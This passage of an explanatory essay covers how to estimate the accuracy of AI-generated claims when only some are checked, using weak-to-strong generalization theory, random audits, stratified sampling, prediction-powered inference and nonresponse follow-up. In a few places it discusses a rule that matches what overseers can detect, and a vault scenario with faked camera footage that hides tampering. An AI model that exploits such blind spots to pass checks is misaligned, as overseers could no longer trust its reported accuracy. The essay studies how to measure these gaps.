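The experiments still provide some evidence about questions people can't answer. If models had failed to generalize from eighth-grade to college science, there would be little reason to expect success across larger gaps. Because they succeeded, an optimist can argue that how hard a question is for people has no special importance inside a model, so the same mechanism should also work on questions beyond human knowledge. The decline from 74 to 57 per cent suggests some caution, but it concerns the distance between training and test questions, and nobody can measure how far the questions people can't answer are from the training questions. The tests with Bob and with the character's opinion avoid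 part of the objection because the two rules give different answers there, but the researchers had to invent the false beliefs, and the results were mixed.

### A condition for labels to extend beyond the region they cover

Theory can identify the conditions needed for training on one region to work in another. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a classifier trained on labels that cover only some of the examples. They note that the covered and uncovered examples do not overlap, so reweighting the covered examples cannot make them represent the uncovered ones.

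In their example, a crude rule labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse is true. It doesn't label any other reviews. A classifier that only counts words could fit these labels perfectly by looking for those two words, and would learn nothing about the other reviews. A classifier that starts from a pretrained model's representation of the text can do much better, because it treats reviews with similar meanings alike.

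The argument uses the idea of neighbours, such as two reviews that are paraphrases of each other. It needs two conditions:

1. **Robustness.** The classifier gives most reviews the same label as their neighbours.
2. **Expansion.** Take any set of uncovered reviews, all truly positive or all truly negative, that the classifier might get wrong. If the set makes up a share *u* of the uncovered reviews of that kind, and *u* is above some small number *q*, then its neighbours make up more than *c* × *u* of the covered reviews of the same kind.

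In the simplest case, all the labels are correct. Suppose the classifier is wrong about a share *u* of the uncovered positive reviews and robust on all of those. It then gives the same wrong label to their covered neighbours, where it disagrees with the training labels. By expansion, it must disagree with more than *c* × *u* of those labels. If it in fact disagrees with only a share *e*, then *u* can be at most *e*/*c*, unless it is below *q* anyway. Adding the reviews on which the classifier isn't robust gives

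uncovered error ≤ share not robust + max(*q*, *e*/*c*).

With *e* = 0.02, *q* = 0.05, *c* = 0.5 and 3 per cent of reviews not robust, the error is at most 8 per cent. If the uncovered reviews have fewer covered neighbours, so that *c* = 0.1, the limit rises to 23 per cent.

The full theorem also allows for wrong labels if they are a minority and the uncovered reviews have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled reviews. Lang and colleagues tested it on film reviews from IMDb, using a language model to write paraphrases. The table shows the worst of five training runs.

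| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among covered reviews | 11% | 33% |
| Limit on uncovered error | 37% | 33% |
| Actual uncovered error | 16% | 29% |

The classifier did much better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word or equal numbers of both, and its error stayed within the limit. The limits are estimates rather than guarantees, because the researchers used a random search to look for the set of reviews with the fewest neighbours, as an exact search is too slow.

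By the same reasoning, a training method that favours robust classifiers would tend to reject the belief rule if expansion held with a small *q*. The rule matches every checked claim, so *e* is zero, but in the example with 1,000 claims it gets 40 per cent of the unchecked ones wrong. Under expansion, it could make that many errors only if it often gave different answers to neighbouring claims.

Whether this happens depends on what counts as a neighbour. If scenes in the vault are neighbours when similar things happen in them, an obvious case of tampering is a neighbour of a slightly better hidden one, and the belief rule changes its answer somewhere between obvious and invisible tampering. If scenes are neighbours when they look alike on camera, the neighbours of invisible tampering are all scenes that look untampered, and they include none of the tampering that people have detected. Expansion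 then fails, and the belief rule can be perfectly robust while missing every such case. A model's internal representation might group scenes in either way, and labels on simple scenes do not show which.

Researchers can in principle check expansion on a finite sample, but they need the true labels of the uncovered examples to know which ones a classifier gets wrong. Lang and colleagues had those labels because anyone can read a film review and tell whether the writer liked the film.

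## How can verification be arranged so that the unchecked part can be estimated?

In the earlier example of two worlds with the same records, either 90 per cent or 23 per cent of the unchecked claims were true, and no amount of further checking of the same kind could show which. An auditor can find out by checking 200 of the unchecked claims, chosen at random. She should find about 180 true claims in the first world and about 47 in the second.

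The auditor doesn't need to know why people left these claims unchecked, because the lottery gives each claim the same chance of being checked. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) requires known propensities above zero, and here the auditor sets and records them. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) explains that survey statisticians treat the outcomes as fixed and attribute all the randomness to the draw. The estimate therefore needs no model of how people choose what to check.

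Suppose an auditor draws 200 claims from a large set in which 84.5 per cent are true. The standard error of her estimate is √(0.845 × 0.155/200), or about 2.6 percentage points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 5 points either way. Checking 200 claims gives almost the same precision whether the set contains ten thousand claims or ten million.

### Two uses of a random audit

The simplest use is to estimate overall accuracy. If volunteers have already checked part of the collection, the auditor can draw her whole sample from the rest. In the second world, volunteers have checked 40 per cent of the claims, and 90 per cent of those are true. If the auditor samples 200 of the remaining claims and finds that 47 are true, the estimate for the whole collection is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 23.5, or about 50 per cent. Its standard error is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if she had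 drawn the 200 from the whole collection. The estimate assumes that the volunteers' verdicts are correct.

An audit can also supply weights for a larger, self-selected set of checks. Suppose the auditor draws 200 claims from the whole collection of 10,000 and finds that 100 are true and 100 are false. Volunteers had already checked 72 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones, so the estimated propensities are 0.72 and 0.08. Each claim that volunteers checked is weighted by the inverse of its propensity, so a true claim counts 1.39 times and a false one 12.5 times.

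These weights add nothing to the estimate of overall accuracy, because they were chosen to reproduce the audit's figure of 50 per cent. They help with narrower questions, for which the audit contains too few claims. Suppose the volunteers checked 200 chemistry claims and found 160 true and 40 false. The weighted counts are 222 true and 500 false, which suggests that 31 per cent of all chemistry claims are true. The audit would contain only about 14 chemistry claims.

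The chemistry estimate assumes that a claim's truth affects its chance of being checked the same way in chemistry as elsewhere. The auditor can partly test this by comparing the number of chemistry claims implied by the weights, about 722, with the number in the collection. If the collection contains 1,200, the propensities are wrong for chemistry, though a match would not prove them right. The propensities are also imprecise, because the weight for false claims depends on only eight claims. If there had been five, that weight would be 20.

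### Checking hard claims more often

The auditor can give some claims a higher chance of being drawn than others. In a large collection with the same proportions as the 1,000-claim example, 70 per cent of the claims are easy to check and 30 per cent are hard. Of the easy claims, 95 per cent are true, and of the hard ones, 60 per cent. If the auditor draws 200 claims at random, each with the same chance, about 60 will be hard. If she instead draws 100 easy and 100 hard claims at random, she can expect 95 of the easy ones and 60 of the hard ones to be true.

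The plain average, 77.5 per cent, is too low because hard claims make up a larger share of the sample than of the collection. But the auditor knows each group's share of the collection, so she can calculate 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5 per cent. The standard error of this estimate is 2.1 points, compared with 2.6 for a simple lottery with the same number of checks. Reaching 2.1 with a simple lottery would take about 290 checks. For the hard claims alone, the standard error is 4.9 points instead of 6.3.

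The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the best division makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. Here that gives 102 easy and 98 hard claims. If a hard check costs four times as much as an easy one, the auditor should halve the ratio of hard to easy checks.

Auditors can also use a model to help choose which claims to check. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes active inference, in which an investigator with a limited budget chooses strategically which items to label. For example, an auditor might check each claim that a language model is unsure about with probability 0.1 and every other claim with probability 0.01. Weighting each checked claim by the inverse of its probability, 10 or 100, keeps the estimate unbiased. But the estimate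 will be unstable if the model is often confidently wrong, because each confident falsehood in the sample has a weight of 100.

### Claims that the first check does not resolve

Suppose the auditor cannot resolve 30 of her 200 claims, and 150 of the other 170 are true. If she drops the 30, she estimates that 88 per cent are true. The worst-case bounds are 75 per cent (150/200) if all 30 are false and 90 per cent (180/200) if all 30 are true. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to roughly 69 to 94 per cent.

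*The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey, explains why the size of the error is hard to know. Dropping the missing answers shifts an average by the missing share multiplied by the difference between the average for people who answered and the average for those who did not. The researcher knows the share but not the difference. Here, 15 per cent of the claims are unresolved, and if half of them are true, the figure of 88 per cent is 5.7 points too high.

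Trying again to check some of the unresolved claims, with a more expensive method, can supply the missing information. In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed sending a questionnaire by post and then interviewing a random part of those who didn't reply. The American Community Survey has used a version with more steps. According to NORC, a survey research organisation, the Census Bureau contacted households by post, then by telephone, and then drew a subsample of those it still hadn't reached.

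The auditor can do the same by drawing 10 of the 30 unresolved claims at random and giving each to a specialist for a day. Suppose the specialists find four true and four false, and cannot resolve the other two. Each of the 10 represents three claims, so the 30 contain an estimated 12 true claims, 12 false ones and 6 unresolved ones. The range for the whole set is now 81 to 84 per cent (162/200 to 168/200), instead of 75 to 90. The standard error at the lower end is about 3.4 points. It would have been 2.8 if the specialists had taken on all 30, but that would have required 20 more days of their work.

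Drawing the 10 at random matters because a checker who pursues the claims that look most promising is selecting again, and the results may not represent the rest. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, study business surveys in which each follow-up attempt to reach a large firm costs more than the one before, except for the final attempt. They call it debatable whether, without a random subsample, the small businesses that respond are still a probability sample, since those businesses in effect opt in.

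The two claims that the specialists could not resolve belong to what survey statisticians call the hard core. *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents* (Rao, 1986) proposes estimators for surveys that contain such cases. Without further assumptions, an auditor can only report the range for claims that nobody can resolve.

### Combining an audit with a model's predictions

An auditor can get more out of 200 checks if a model has predicted whether each claim in the collection is true. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, average the predictions over the whole collection and then correct that average with the checked claims. If *f* is the prediction for a claim and *Y* is 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, the estimate is

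(1/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y* − *f*).

The first sum covers all *N* claims and the second only the *n* audited ones. Suppose the predictions average 0.90 over 10,000 claims and 0.91 over the 200 audited ones, of which 169 are true. The predictions for the audited claims are too high by an average of 0.91 − 0.845 = 0.065, so the estimated share of all claims that are true is 0.90 − 0.065, or 83.5 per cent.

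This is the doubly robust estimator with the audit's sampling rate as the propensity. Mozer traces it to the difference estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. It is unbiased however bad the predictions are, because the random sample measures their average error. Good predictions make it more precise, since its variance is approximately the variance of *Y* − *f* divided by *n*. If *Y* − *f* has a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 1.8 points instead of 2.6. Without the predictions, the auditor would have to check about 420 claims to get the same precision.

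How much predictions reduce the number of labels needed varies by application. Angelopoulos and colleagues drew random samples from data sets in which they knew every outcome, and counted how many labels a researcher would need to reach a given conclusion. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels with predictions and 449 without. A question about income and health insurance took 5,569 with predictions and 6,653 without. Treating the predictions as true gave intervals that missed the correct value in every application.

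Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. A later version, PPI++, multiplies each prediction by a number λ, which shrinks towards zero when the predictions are uninformative. But estimating λ adds some error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for normally distributed data that PPI++ helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20.

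The model must not have learned from the audited labels, or its errors on them will be too small. When Song and colleagues trained a house-price model on the same labels they used for the correction, some of their 90 per cent intervals contained the true value only about half the time. The intervals contained it close to 90 per cent of the time when the training data were separate.

The auditor should also use a separate correction for each group they want to compare. Suppose a model that judges claims overrates one AI system's accuracy by 8 points and another's by 2. A single correction for both would leave the difference between the systems wrong by 6 points, and Mozer shows that more labels do not reduce this kind of error. Mozer also warns that providers often update language models without notice, so the auditor needs to use the same version of the judging model for the audited claims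 and the rest.

### Predictions and self-selected checks

Prediction-powered inference loses its guarantee when people choose which claims to check. In the 1,000-claim example, they checked 210 easy claims and 6 hard ones. Suppose a model correctly gives every easy claim a 95 per cent chance of being true, but gives every hard claim 90 per cent when the correct figure is 60. Its predictions average 93.5 per cent over the whole set. Because so few of the checked claims are hard, the predictions for them are too high by only 0.8 percentage points on average, which gives a corrected estimate of 92.7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 89.5 to 95.8 and excludes the true value of 84.5. Checking a hundred times as many claims in the same way would only narrow the interval around 92.7.

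Song and colleagues showed the problem on 46,418 records of house prices by making expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to have a label as the rest. Every method they tried gave biased results, including the analysis that used only the labels, and the bias generally grew with the strength of selection. They say the assumption that labels are missing completely at random is largely untestable, and they advise researchers to justify it by how they collected the data. A random audit meets this assumption because the entries to be labelled are chosen at random.

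Extensions published in 2025 and 2026 relax this assumption, mostly by allowing labels to be missing at random given recorded features. *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap* (2025) allows the propensities to be estimated and to shrink as the data set grows. It also acknowledges that labels missing not at random would require substantially different methods.

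*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses the case where the labels come from one population and the question concerns another. It multiplies two weights, one for the change in population and one for selection. If hard claims make up 30 per cent of last year's claims but 60 per cent of this year's, and people check 2 per cent of the hard claims, each checked hard claim gets a weight of 2 × 50 = 100. Adding predicted errors makes the method more stable. On hospital records, it tracked a model's true error better than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. It still requires positivity and assumes that the recorded features explain the selection, an assumption that Ulichney and Coston say the data cannot directly test.

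If unrecorded reasons affected which claims were checked, the predictions can still serve as shadow variables, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, but only if the exclusion restriction holds. A small random audit of the unchecked claims requires neither that restriction nor the assumption that the recorded features explain which claims were checked.

### What a random audit cannot show

An audit estimates what share of a set of claims is false, but it does not identify which unchecked claims are false. Even if all 200 audited claims are true, up to 1.5 per cent of the whole set could be false at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 150 claims in 10,000. The estimate applies only to the set from which the auditor drew the sample, so a new version of the AI system needs a new audit.

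Checkers' mistakes directly affect the estimate. If they accept one in five of the false hard claims, the audit's expected result rises from 84.5 to 86.9 per cent, and a larger sample would not correct this. Mistakes may well be more common on hard claims. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) judged only 45.3 per cent of 108 human annotations correct on one difficult task, marking faults and other features in texts, though it includes no easy task for comparison. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found many errors in two collections that researchers use as a reference when testing language models on logic.

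Assigning claims to checkers at random can expose some of these mistakes. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis used this method for survey interviewers, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*. If one checker accepts more claims than another, by a margin too large to be chance, the difference must come from the checkers. But random assignment does not reveal mistakes that all of them make. A claim that every checker would wrongly believe, such as the one about the vault with the faked camera footage, is recorded in the audit as true.

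### What to record

An analyst can use a check properly only if the record shows how it came about.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The list from which the auditor drew | Defines the set that the estimate describes |
| Who or what chose the claim | Separates lottery draws from users' own choices |
| Why they chose it | Helps to model the self-selected checks |
| The probability of selection | Gives the weight |
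| Every attempt, including failures | Gives the bounds and a list for follow-up |
| Who checked it and whether they saw the model's prediction | Helps to detect checkers' errors |
| The version of the model | Keeps predictions comparable |

The auditor should fill in the first four entries before anyone starts checking, because a checker who already knows the result may remember the reason differently. If a user questioned a claim and the lottery later picked it, the claim belongs in the audit with the lottery's probability, whatever the user's reason was.

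The benefit of random selection can be lost if the records don't show how each claim was chosen. In the 1,000-claim example, the 216 checks that people chose themselves gave 94 per cent, and a random audit of 200 would give about 84.5. An analyst who pooled the two sets would get 89 per cent and, without a record of which checks were which, could not separate them again.
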